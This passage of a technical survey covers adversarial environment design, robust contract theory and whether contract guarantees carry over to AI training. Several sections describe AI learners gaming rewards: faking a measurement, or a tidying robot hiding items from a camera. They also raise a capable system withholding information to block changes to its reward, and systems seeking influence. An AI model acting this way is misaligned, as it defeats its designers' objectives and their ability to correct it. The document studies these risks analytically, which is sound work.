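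Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, estimates regret from drops in the learner's predicted return during an attempt. At each moment, the program adds the reward collected so far to the predicted future reward. If this total peaks at 0.8 and then falls to 0.1, the estimate is about 0.7. When the level involves no chance and the predictions are exact, the best policy can earn at least 0.8, because it could repeat the actions up to the peak and continue from there. Regret is then at least the peak minus the starting prediction. The full method averages over many starting points and time spans, because learned predictions can be wrong.

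They combined this estimate with a generator that builds each part of the maze only when the learner first sees it, so the generator can get a reward for each part instead of a single score for the whole maze. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, replay with the older estimates did very poorly on tests that required the key. Replay with the new estimate did much better, and the generator did best. Its lead grew in 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 mazes, where random sampling seldom produces a useful level. Training with the generator took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL.

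The new estimate can miss the levels that would correct a wrong goal. Overconfident predictions can give unsolvable levels a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the learner has never solved. If a mouse never finds cheese placed away from the corner, those mazes would also score zero, even though they are the ones it needs. An estimate based on the best return so far has the same problem. Early in training, a mouse that still moves partly at random may find the cheese by accident, which gives the adversary evidence that the maze can be solved, but this happens less often as the mouse becomes more practised. PAIRED's antagonist could supply the missing evidence, but only if it learns the true goal itself.

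Levels can also be scored by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's probability of success. This score is highest when the learner succeeds half the time, and it is low for unsolvable and stagnant levels when success on them is rare. But it is also zero if the learner always misses the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether training on learnable levels prevents goal misgeneralisation.

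### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust replay and ReMiDi hold only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED probably won't reach one, because both sides are neural networks and the minimax theorem doesn't apply to their parameters. They also gave the field's first convergence proof, using a simpler adversary.

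The adversary gets a fixed, finite list of levels and chooses the probability $y_\ell$ of training on each. It maximises

$$\sum_{\ell}y_\ell\,G(\pi,\ell)+\tau H(y),$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $\tau$ sets its weight. The entropy term keeps the adversary from putting everything on one level and gives it a single best response to each policy. The learner takes much smaller steps than the adversary, so the adversary can keep up with it. Monette and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies visited during training is nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to it would hardly reduce the adversary's best score.

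A nearly stationary policy can still be far from the best one. A mouse that always runs to the corner might be nearly stationary if no small change to its network made it much more likely to find the cheese elsewhere. The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues requires the policy's largest regret to be close to the smallest possible value, so the two results together don't rule out a wrong goal. Training could also be slow, since halving the tolerance can multiply the proof's bound on the number of steps by 16.

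The entropy term limits how far the adversary can amplify a rare level. The adversary's best response makes each level's probability proportional to $e^{G/\tau}$, where $G$ is the level's regret, apart from a small minimum that the proof requires. With $\tau=0.1$, a level with a regret of 0.9 gets about 8,100 times the probability of one with no regret. If one level in 100,000 on the list has that much regret and the rest have none, its share of training rises to about 7.5%, which is still less than the 10% that random sampling needed in two of the three grid worlds.

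In practice, Monette and colleagues depart from the theory by replacing low-scoring levels during training and using a different learning algorithm. With exact regret, their method was clearly the most robust on the hardest solvable levels of a standard maze benchmark. On a more difficult benchmark, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability, for which they have no proof of convergence.

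### What the designer still has to supply

An adversary can only choose levels that the designer's environment can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by removing all revealing levels from the supply of randomly generated levels. Replay then had none to find, and edits that moved only the walls or the mouse couldn't create any. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese, ACCEL filled its store with revealing levels and the mouse learned the true goal.

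The designer had to make the position of the cheese a free parameter, though she didn't have to know that the mouse might prefer the corner. If she had put the cheese in the corner of every maze and let the adversary vary only the walls, the search could not have exposed the wrong goal. Partial coverage can sometimes be enough. In another experiment, the levels that could reveal the wrong goal had the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Some of the regret-based methods still produced mice that found the cheese in the rest of the maze, while random sampling didn't. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only levels in the adversary's set.

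The reward must also be right on the levels that the adversary selects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong on unusual levels like these. The adversary uses this reward to measure regret, so it will train the learner towards whatever behaviour earns that reward.

Suppose the adversary can furnish the tidying robot's room with or without a sofa, and the designer uses reward A, which counts the items that the ceiling camera no longer detects. In a room with a sofa, tidying properly earns 8 and hiding everything earns 10. Under reward A, tidying properly therefore has a regret of 2 relative to the best policy for that room, and hiding everything has none. The adversary would keep choosing rooms with sofas until the robot learned to hide things, which has a regret of 18 under the true objective. If rooms had been sampled at random and few had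 sofas, the robot might have kept tidying properly, so adversarial training can make a faulty reward more dangerous.

The earlier bound for imperfect rewards applies to each level separately, so the learner's true regret exceeds its regret under the reward by at most twice the largest error in any policy's return. Under reward A that error is too large for the bound to guarantee anything, so the designer would have to correct the reward before an adversary could help her. (A later section covers how designers find and repair such errors.)

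## What can a designer guarantee without knowing what the agent can do?

The adversaries in the previous section can only vary what the designer made variable, so they miss any exploit outside that range. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an employer writes a contract without knowing every way a worker could respond to it. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) proved that if the employer knows just one profitable thing the worker can do, she can guarantee herself a positive expected profit by paying a suitable fixed share of output, whatever else the worker can do. No other single contract guarantees her more.

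### Carroll's model

The designer here is a principal who hires an agent. She sees the agent's output $y \ge 0$ but not the action that produced it. An action is a pair $(F,c)$, where $F$ is the probability distribution of output and $c \ge 0$ is the action's cost to the agent. A contract $w(y)$ sets the payment for each output. Payments can't be negative, so the agent never owes the principal money, a condition economists call limited liability.

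The agent takes the action that maximizes its expected payment minus the action's cost, and the principal's payoff is the expected output minus the expected payment.

The principal knows a set of actions $\mathcal{A}_0$, at least one of which produces more than it costs. The agent's true set $\mathcal{A}$ can be any set that contains these actions, and she has no probabilities for what else is in it. She judges a contract by its worst case,

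$$V(w)=\inf_{\mathcal{A}\supseteq\mathcal{A}_0}V(w\mid\mathcal{A}),$$

where $V(w\mid\mathcal{A})$ is her payoff when the agent best-responds with the actions in $\mathcal{A}$. This is the maximin rule, applied to an agent whose options she can't list.

### The guarantee of a fixed share

Suppose the principal pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of output, and knows an action with expected output $E$ and cost $c$. The agent may do something else, with expected output $e$ and cost $k$. Then

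$$\begin{aligned}\alpha e&\;\ge\;\alpha e-k\\ \alpha e-k&\;\ge\;\alpha E-c\\ (1-\alpha)e&\;=\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\alpha e\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha E-c).\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because costs are never negative, and the second because the agent could have taken the known action. The third holds because the principal's share of the output is a fixed multiple of the agent's share, so a lower bound on the payment gives a lower bound on her profit.

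For example, suppose the known action has an expected output of 100 and a cost of 25.

| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from the known action | Principal's payoff from the known action | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 50 | 25 | 16.7 |

If the agent had only the known action, a share of 25% would be best because it just covers the action's cost. But at that share the agent loses nothing by switching to a useless action, so the designer is guaranteed nothing. A share of 50% gives the best guarantee.

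In general, the guarantee equals $E+c-(\alpha E+c/\alpha)$. The bracket is smallest when its two terms are equal, so the best share is $\sqrt{c/E}$ and the best guarantee is $(\sqrt E-\sqrt c)^2$. If the principal knows several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest $\sqrt E-\sqrt c$, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. An action with an output of 64 and a cost of 4 creates a surplus of 60, compared with 75 in the example, but it gives a guarantee of 36 instead of 25.

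Hurwicz and Shapiro assumed a known shape for costs when they derived the equal split, whereas Carroll's result requires no assumption about how cost and output are related.

### One unknown action is enough

Under a half share, the agent earns 25 from the known action. If it also has a shortcut that produces 51 at no cost, it takes the shortcut and earns 25.5, and the principal's payoff falls from 50 to 25.5. A shortcut that produces only slightly more than 50 would bring her payoff almost down to 25, so a half share can't guarantee her more than 25.

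A fixed share ensures only that the agent can't collect a large payment without producing a large output. Novikov goes too far in interpreting the theorem to mean that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. The shortcut benefits the agent but roughly halves the principal's payoff.

The agent takes only one action, and the actions it passes over don't affect anyone's payoff. Carroll therefore finds the same worst case whether the agent may have any number of unknown actions or at most one, as long as that one could be anything. For the same reason, a nearly complete list of the agent's actions doesn't protect the principal. To raise the guarantee, she must discover a better action that the agent can take or learn something about what the missing actions could be.

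### Why no other contract guarantees more

If the principal instead pays a bonus for reaching a target, an unknown action can leave it with very little. Suppose the known action produces 200 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the principal pays 100 whenever output reaches 120. The agent still expects a payment of 50 and keeps 25 after the action's cost. But it may also have a free action that produces 120 slightly more than a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers this action because it earns slightly more than 25, but expected output is only about 30, which leaves the principal with about 5.

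Carroll's proof shows how to replace any such contract with a linear one that guarantees at least as much. On a graph with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical axis, the contract is a curve. An action that always produces the same output is a point on the curve. An action with a random output averages several such points, so it lies in the region enclosed by a string pulled tight around the curve. The agent takes only actions that pay at least 25 on average, because the known action leaves it with that much. Among these, the worst for the principal is where the horizontal line at 25 meets the left edge of the region, which in the example is at an output of 30.

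Some straight line touches the region at this worst point and has the whole region on or below it. In the example, the line starts at zero and passes through an output of 120 and a payment of 100. As a contract, this line pays the agent five sixths of output. The new contract never pays less than the old one, so the known action is worth at least as much to the agent as before. Along the line, the principal's profit rises with the payment, so an agent that insists on at least 25 can't reduce her profit below the old worst case. Her guaranteed profit rises from 5 to about 11.7.

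If the line starts above zero, the new contract includes a fixed payment. The principal can drop that payment without changing what the agent does, and the contract then pays only a share of output.

Carroll also gives a quicker proof. The principal replaces the bonus contract with a fixed share equal to the fraction of output that the bonus contract pays on average for the known action. In this example, that is 50 out of 100, or one half. Suppose an unknown action would lower output to 60 under this share. Under the bonus contract, an action with the same cost could produce the known action's results 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. Both sides would then get the same payoffs as under the fixed share, so the bonus contract can't have a better guarantee.

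Other contracts can match the linear one's guarantee. For example, paying 100 only for an output of exactly 200 also guarantees 25. But if every known action except doing nothing could produce any possible output, all the best contracts are linear.

### What the guarantee costs

A principal who knows all the agent's possible actions can usually do better with a nonlinear contract. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with possible outputs of 0, 1 and 7. The agent can do nothing, work at a cost of 1 for an expected output of 4, or work at a cost of 2 for an expected output of 6. Carroll's formula gives the agent a share of about 58%. The table compares this share with the best bonus and a half share, assuming that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour.

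| Contract | Payoff if there are no other actions | Guarantee if there may be others |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 3 for an output of 7 | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% of output | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 58% of output | 2.54 | 1.07 |

The bonus is best if the list is complete and worst if it isn't. Raising the share from 50% to 58% adds only 0.07 to the guarantee and loses 0.46 if the list is complete, so a principal who thinks it probably is might well stop at 50%. The loss from using a linear contract can be much larger than in this example. Dütting and colleagues report that with $n$ known actions and no unknown ones, the best contract can earn up to $n$ times as much as the best linear one.

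### Why a menu of contracts does not help

The agent knows its own actions, so the principal might try to learn about them by offering several contracts and letting it choose one. If she knew that the agent could produce 50 for free, she could offer it a tiny share and keep almost all of the 50, instead of the 25 she keeps when she offers half.

Carroll proves that a menu nevertheless guarantees no more than a single contract. Suppose the principal offers only the contract that the agent would choose from the menu if it had just the known actions, and the agent then takes a new action that leaves the principal with less than the menu guaranteed. If the agent had this action and the whole menu, it would switch to another contract only if that left it at least as well off. It would still take the new action, because no known action would leave it as well off under any contract on the menu.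 The output would be the same and the agent's payment at least as high, so the principal would again get less than the menu guaranteed, which is a contradiction.

### The premises

The proof needs a wide range of possible unknown actions. If these actions could only resemble the known ones, the worst case might not lie on the edge of the region in the graph, and a nonlinear contract could do better. The range can still exclude some actions that seem unrealistic, such as producing a large output for free. Carroll does this by letting the principal know a minimum cost for each level of expected output. If this minimum rises at a rate that never slows, a linear contract is still best. In the first example, suppose an expected output of $x$ costs at least $x^2/400$. The free shortcut is then impossible, and the half share guarantees 50 instead of 25.

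If the minimum cost also depends on other things the principal can observe, the best contract is a weighted sum of output and these observations, plus a constant. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* also covers an expert who gathers information for the principal's decision. The principal pays the expert a fraction of what a decision based on the report would earn, plus an amount that depends on how events turn out. She may get a better guarantee by calculating the fraction from a shorter list of decisions than the one she chooses from.

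Limited liability keeps the guarantee well below the full surplus. Without it, the principal could sell the agent the entire output for 75, what the known action earns after its cost. The agent could always break even by taking that action, and the principal would get 75 whatever the agent did. Under limited liability she can't do this, because an agent whose output was worth less than 75 would owe her money.

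The designer must also know a lower limit on the agent's costs. If unknown actions could bring the agent a private benefit of up to 20 (a cost of −20), the agent might accept a payment 20 lower than before and produce correspondingly less output, and the best guarantee would fall to about 10.8. If the private benefit could reach 75, no contract would guarantee anything. Carroll concludes that the model doesn't suit an agent that might steal all the output.

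Finally, the principal must be able to observe and pay for the output itself. If the agent could make an output of zero look like 51 at no cost, the half share would pay it 25.5 for nothing. The principal would lose that amount, because her own part of the output would no longer be a fixed multiple of the payment. (The next section asks whether these premises hold when the agent is an AI system in training.)

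### Drawing the contract at random

The principal can guarantee more by choosing the share at random than by fixing it. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, tossing a coin to choose between it and a slightly smaller share guarantees the principal more.

In the main example, the worst action against a 50% share is free and produces 50, and the worst action against a 45% share is free and produces about 44. An agent who had both would always take the one that produces 50, so the other would do no extra harm. Expected output is therefore 50 in the worst case under either share, and the principal pays less for it when the coin picks 45%. This raises her guarantee from 25 to 26.25.

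The best random contract spreads the draw over many shares. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, first prove that the principal can replace every contract in a lottery with a linear one, keeping the same probabilities, without lowering her guarantee. They then find the best lottery over shares. It runs from zero to a highest share $\alpha^*$, and the probability of drawing a share of at most $\alpha$ is

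$$G(\alpha)=\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-\alpha^*)}.$$

Write $L$ for $-\ln(1-\alpha^*)$ and $e(\alpha)$ for the expected output when the agent receives the share $\alpha$. The lottery's density is $1/((1-\alpha)L)$, which cancels the fraction $1-\alpha$ that the principal keeps. Her average payoff is therefore

$$\int_0^{\alpha^*}(1-\alpha)\,e(\alpha)\,\frac{d\alpha}{(1-\alpha)L}\;=\;\frac1L\int_0^{\alpha^*}e(\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^*E-c}{L}.$$

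The last step uses the fact that a small increase in the agent's share raises its payoff by that increase times its output. Integrating output over shares from zero to $\alpha^*$ therefore gives at least the agent's payoff at $\alpha^*$, which is at least what the known action would earn it at that share.

With an output of 100 and a cost of 25, the best value of $\alpha^*$ is about 62%, and the lottery guarantees about 38, compared with 25 for the best fixed share. The ratio between the two guarantees grows without limit as the cost of the known action approaches its output. At a cost of 90, the best fixed share guarantees 0.26 and the best lottery about 2.05, nearly eight times as much. The absolute gain is only about 1.8, however, because the total surplus is just 10.

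The agent must see which share the principal has drawn before it acts. If it saw only the lottery, it would respond to the average share, and she could offer that average directly instead. Kambhampati and colleagues assume that when the agent is indifferent between actions, it chooses the one that is worst for the principal, so the guarantee doesn't depend on favourable tie-breaking. Drawing at random from menus of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee.

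### When the timing is plausible

The calculation assumes that the agent's set of actions is fixed before the principal draws a share. If the worst-case set could depend on the share drawn, each share would guarantee only what it does when used alone, and the average guarantee would be no better than that of the best fixed share.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that randomising should help if the uncertainty is about a physical process, such as which agent the principal hires or which production methods are feasible. A lottery held just before the agent sees its contract can't change those facts. The argument is weaker if someone can create new actions after seeing the lottery's result. For example, a firm that sells shortcuts could design one for whichever contract the lottery selects.

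Even when the timing is right, the guarantee is an average over draws. In the example, the agent's share is 25% or less in about 30% of draws, and the contract then guarantees nothing by itself. Kambhampati points out that decision theorists disagree about whether randomising reduces this kind of uncertainty. A principal who hires many agents and draws separately for each has a better reason to rely on the average than one who hires a single agent once.

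### When the agent can keep searching

A linear contract is no longer best if the agent can try several projects in turn. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) studies an agent that pays a cost to learn what each project yields, may stop at any time, and hands over one result. The principal knows only one of the projects. She should offer a contract like debt, under which she keeps everything up to some level and pays the agent only out of the excess.

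Suppose the known project costs 25 and yields 200 half the time and nothing otherwise. With a debt of 150, the agent gets 50 if the project succeeds, which just covers the cost on average. The principal expects 75, the project's entire surplus. A safe unknown project that yields 60 for free can't hurt her. The agent gets nothing from it because 60 is less than the debt, so the agent loses nothing by trying the known project as well (Durandard and colleagues assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour). The agent would stop early only for a result above 150, which would give the principal 150.

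The best linear contract for the same project again gives the agent a half share, but it guarantees only 50. A smaller share would leave the principal more of the known project's output, but an agent who found a safe and mediocre result could then stop before trying the known project.

The debt contract would fail in Carroll's model, where the agent takes only one action. The known action leaves the agent with nothing after its cost, so the agent would prefer a free long shot that produces 200 once in a thousand attempts, which would earn the principal 0.15 on average. An agent that can search may take the same long shot, but if the long shot fails, the agent can still take the known action. The best contract therefore depends on whether trying one action prevents the agent from trying another.

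Durandard and colleagues prove that a contract is optimal in their model if and only if it always leaves the principal at least the smaller of the whole result and the known project's surplus, and the agent's expected payment from that project equals the project's cost. In the example, paying the agent half of anything above 100 is also optimal. If the agent can repeat projects without limit, only the pure debt contract is optimal, and the guarantee rises to 150 because the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. If the principal knows several projects, she can't generally secure the full surplus, but the best contract still includes some debt.

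### Teams of agents

Agents in a team affect each other's results, so they are playing a game that the principal may not fully know. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) find that robust contracts must then align the agents' interests with one another. In their model, the agents all know the game, but the principal knows only some of the combinations of actions available to them. If she keeps whatever the agents don't receive, her best guarantee again comes from paying each of them a fixed share of the team's output.

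Agents who share the team's output can still rely on each other's work. In a team of five, at least one agent gets a share of 20% or less. If that agent could add 100 to output at a cost of 25, it would receive at most 20, so it wouldn't do the work. Dai and Toikka show that the principal can guarantee herself a positive profit only if the actions she knows are productive enough, which is a stronger condition than in Carroll's model.

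Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, finds that robust contracts must generally link agents' pay, even when the agents work independently and the principal can see each one's results. When the agents are alike and each either succeeds or fails, each one's pay must rise with the other's performance.

### Known actions with unknown risks

A principal may know every action and its average result but not how the results vary. Dütting and colleagues report an earlier proof that linear contracts give the principal the best worst-case payoff here too, as long as output is a single number. Suppose every action produces either nothing or the largest possible output, with probabilities that match its known average. Any contract then makes only the payments it sets for those two outputs, so it has the same effect as a contract that follows the straight line between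 them. Under the straight-line contract, expected payments depend only on averages, so the principal gets the same payoff however the results vary. The original contract's worst-case payoff can be no higher than this.

Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extends the result to agents that divide their effort among several tasks, where there is no single lowest or highest outcome to join. Zuo calculates, for each choice of effort, the highest expected payment that any distribution with the right averages could produce, then finds the effort for which this payment exceeds the agent's cost by the most. A flat surface that touches the graph of highest payments at that effort defines a contract that pays a fixed rate for each task, plus a constant that the principal can drop. Under this contract, the agent chooses the same effort, and the principal gets at least the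 original contract's worst-case payoff.

Zuo also finds that linear contracts are robust when several principals share one agent. In teams where the agents don't know how results vary, a single nonlinear contract can lead every agent to make no effort. All these results assume that the principal knows what each level of effort costs and what it produces on average, so they don't cover actions she has never thought of.

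## Do guarantees from contract theory hold for the training of AI systems?

Carroll shows that a contract paying the agent a fixed share of output guarantees the principal a profit, even if the agent can take actions the principal has never thought of. Training an AI system meets most of the premises behind this result. But the designer can usually observe only a measurement of the output she cares about, and the guarantee fails if the learner can fake that measurement.

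### Premises that training meets

Like Carroll's agent, a learner faces terms that the designer fixed in advance, and it maximises its expected return to the extent that training succeeds. The theorem also requires the designer to name one worthwhile action. Designers can often do this, for example by pointing to a policy that people have demonstrated, but the learner has to be able to find that policy.

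Limited liability doesn't constrain a designer, because rewards, unlike wages, can be negative.

The largest difference is that rewards are free. An employer who raises the worker's share keeps less for herself, but a reward is only a number, so the designer can pay any multiple $\alpha$ of output and still keep all of it. Suppose the known policy has output $E$ and cost $c$, where the cost stands for anything else that training penalises, such as distance from a reference policy. The learner adopts another policy, with output $e$, only if $\alpha e\ge\alpha E-c$, so

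$$e\;\ge\;E-\frac{c}{\alpha}.$$

With an output of 100 and a cost of 25, a reward of half the output guarantees the designer 50, a reward equal to the output guarantees 75, and a reward of ten times the output guarantees 97.5. The guarantee rises with the share, so a designer who could observe her true objective would have no reason to search for the best share.

Free rewards also help with the large private benefits that Carroll warns about. An employer has no guarantee if the agent might have a private benefit of 75, but a designer who sets the reward at ten times the output would still be guaranteed 90, because the benefit is small compared with the reward.

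### A faked measurement

These guarantees assume that the reward depends on the output itself. If the contract instead pays half of measured output, and the agent has an unknown free action that makes the measurement read 60 while producing nothing, the agent could collect 30 for no output.

| Action | True output | Measured output | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 100 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
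| Faking | 0 | 60 | 30 | −30 |

The agent fakes the measurement, and the principal loses 30 under a contract that was supposed to guarantee her 25.

In training, the designer loses nothing by giving the reward of 30, but she gets an output of 0 instead of 100. She could deter this fake by setting the reward equal to measured output, since honest work would then leave the learner with 75 and faking with 60. But if the learner can fake a measurement of 100 or more, it gains more from faking than from honest work, whatever multiple of measured output she gives as the reward. Such a fake works like a private benefit that grows in proportion to the reward, so raising the reward can't outweigh it as it could an ordinary private benefit.

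She can still get a guarantee if she knows a limit on the faking. If the measurement is right for the known policy and can't overstate any policy's output by more than $\varphi$, the earlier bound becomes

$$e\;\ge\;E-\frac{c}{\alpha}-\varphi.$$

This is a one-sided version of the $2\varepsilon$ bound for imperfect rewards. When $\varphi$ is 60, a designer who sets the reward at ten times the measured output is guaranteed only 37.5. She no longer needs to know what the learner can do, but she needs to know how far any policy could distort her sensor readings, which may be just as hard.

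### Paying less for what can be measured

Economists have studied imperfect measures for decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Some teachers also cheated, including one in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers.

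Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus. In their model, a building contractor divides time between work that the homeowner can't measure, such as attention to detail, and work that she can, such as finishing on schedule. The job is worthless without the unmeasured work. The contractor enjoys working up to a point, and so will put in some effort for a fixed wage and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

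Suppose the contractor will work eight hours for a fixed wage, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. Four hours of each give a value of 16. If the owner adds even a tiny bonus for speed, the value falls to zero. The contractor then spends all eight hours on speed, because an hour of care is just as tiring and earns nothing extra.

The result holds for a risk-neutral agent, so it could apply to a learner that maximises expected return. But it depends on the effort the agent supplies without a bonus. Training a learner from scratch on a constant reward doesn't favour any policy over another. A pretrained language model is closer to the contractor because it behaves usefully before the designer rewards anything. For such a model, a weak incentive corresponds to a strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and Holmstrom and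 Milgrom's argument is a reason to keep that penalty strong when the reward omits something essential.

They also suggest two alternatives to weakening incentives. An employer can forbid activities that compete with the unmeasured work, or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. Similarly, a designer could remove tools that a learner doesn't need, or train separate models for separate tasks.

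None of these measures protects her against an action she hasn't imagined. The owner in the model knows that care matters and that her contract ignores it, but a designer who doesn't know what her reward leaves out can't tell how weak to make the incentive.

### Keeping the reward secret

If agents exploit a reward because they know exactly how it works, the designer might try hiding the details. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions.

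In one model, an agent works on two tasks, and only the agent knows which of the two it finds easier. The principal wants a balance of both. If she announces how much she will pay for each task, no linear contract or menu of linear contracts gets both types of agent to work on both tasks. She can instead announce two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin after the work is done to decide which one applies. A risk-averse agent then spreads its effort across the tasks so that its pay depends less on the toss.

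Suppose one scheme pays 3 per unit of work on the first task and 1 on the second, the other reverses these rates, and the agent knows only that the two schemes are equally likely. An agent with ten units of effort earns 20 for certain if it splits them equally. If it puts everything into the first task, it earns either 30 or 10, which averages 20. A cautious agent therefore prefers the equal split, but a learner that maximises expected return is indifferent. If the first task is even slightly easier, the learner puts all its effort there.

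Ederer and colleagues prove that some openly announced contract beats the secretive one if the agent's dislike of risk is too weak to make the agent work on both tasks. Standard reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which the agent has no dislike of risk, because replacing a random reward with its average leaves the expected return unchanged. The designer could imitate a dislike of risk by training the agent on the square root of its total reward, which is higher on average when the agent splits its effort. But that is a different reward, which favours balance and works just as well when announced openly.

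Secrecy is also hard to maintain in training, because the learner repeatedly receives the reward and adjusts to it. Secrecy only affects how an agent divides effort among tasks that the designer already measures. Hiding the weights on two measurements doesn't deter a trick that raises both.

### Why loopholes return

California once required motorcyclists to "wear helmets", and some riders strapped them to their arms. A company that paid typists by the keystroke found one of them eating lunch with one hand and repeatedly hitting the nearest key with the other. In *Loopholes*, Jehiel and Newman (2009) use these cases to ask why principals keep making such mistakes when they can learn from one another.

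In one model of contracting, a contract without loopholes prevents the cheating that would show it was needed. Principals in the model look at how a few earlier agents behaved before writing their own contracts. If those agents worked under strict contracts, none of them cheated, and a principal who observes this becomes more confident that cheating is impossible. She then offers a cheaper contract, her agent exploits it, and principals who see this go back to strict contracts.

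A numerical example of the model shows when a principal will risk being cheated. A successful project is worth 0.8, and an agent paid $w$ for success works until its chance of success is $w$. If cheating is impossible, the best wage is 0.4, which gives an average profit of 0.16. If the agent can cheat and gets a private benefit of 0.6 per unit of effort from cheating, a wage of 0.4 earns the principal nothing. A wage of 0.6 is just enough to keep the agent honest, and it earns the principal 0.12 whether or not the agent can cheat. She therefore chooses the lower wage whenever she is more than 75% sure that cheating is impossible, and seeing a few honest agents may be enough to convince her.

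An AI developer could make the same mistake by relaxing a safeguard because no recent model had exploited the gap it closed. Jehiel and Newman point out that a public record of past cheating would be valuable, and AI researchers have begun to keep such records, including the 26 first-hand accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected. But the principals in the model know every conceivable way to cheat and are unsure only which are feasible. AI designers are worse off because they may face an exploit that isn't in any record of old ones.

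### Contracts that leave things out

A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts between people. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, covering the foreseeable ones takes effort, and some things cannot be verified. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the terms later.

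Economists have suggested giving an agent property rights when its contract can't cover everything, so that it receives the final returns from its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that for an AI system this amounts to giving it the right reward function, which is the problem the designer started with. If the designer plans to revise the reward later, a capable system that expects this might withhold information to prevent the change.

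Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on the courts, customs and shared expectations that supply a contract's unwritten terms. A cleaner whose contract mentions only a clear floor knows that pushing everything under the sofa doesn't count. They propose research on AI systems that can fill in unwritten terms in the same way.

A system that reliably respected unwritten terms would need a much less complete reward, but building one is a research programme that offers no guarantee so far. The learner in the Stackelberg model is indifferent to unwritten terms. To make it respect them, the designer would have to reward it for doing so, which would require measuring whether it did.

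### Do smarter agents cause bigger losses?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what this literature implies for highly capable systems. The argument began with Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which suggests that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure, crowding out what they can't. Christiano also fears that training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves.

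The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect a catastrophe of this kind. It has found that many things, such as hidden actions and noisy results, make agents harder to manage, but it hasn't found that intelligence does. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses they predict are modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who hires people to run the kingdom, and doubts that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off. Hanson thinks that anyone who believes AI is different has to show why.

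Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, raised this with Christiano, who said that the scenario doesn't require the agents to extract unusually large gains from their principals. AI systems could earn ordinary gains and later use them to compete with people for influence, which these models don't study.

Carlier and Davidson also consider accidents in which an AI system does something harmful that its designer never anticipated. Nearly all the models rule out such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which the principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action, and that theorists may have neglected such models because the conclusion is so obvious. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal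 reasons less well than the agent. They doubt that modelling principals who are unaware of some actions would teach much, since the result follows directly from what the modeller assumes about those actions.

Hanson answered in the comments that people can make such complaints about any theory, and that simple models like supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow quickly from their assumptions. Carroll's theorem supports Hanson, since the principal in it doesn't know what the agent can do and its conclusion is far from obvious. The theorem also supports the claim about intelligence, because the guarantee holds however many extra actions a cleverer agent discovers.

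But the guarantee holds only when the principal can observe the output. If she sees only a measurement of it, each new ability may give the agent a new way to fake the measurement, and a more capable agent can do more harm under the same contract. Hanson's child monarch is safe with brilliant advisers if the child can count the treasury, but much less safe if the advisers write the accounts. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well people will be able to check what AI systems produce, which is close to Christiano's original concern about measurement.

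### Rewards that a sound check decides

For some tasks, a designer can check the result without trusting the learner. For example, a formal proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Checking a proof is routine even when finding one is extremely hard. Suppose the learner earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts its proof of a given statement and 0 otherwise. If the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof, then no policy can earn the reward without proving the statement, even one the designer never thought of.

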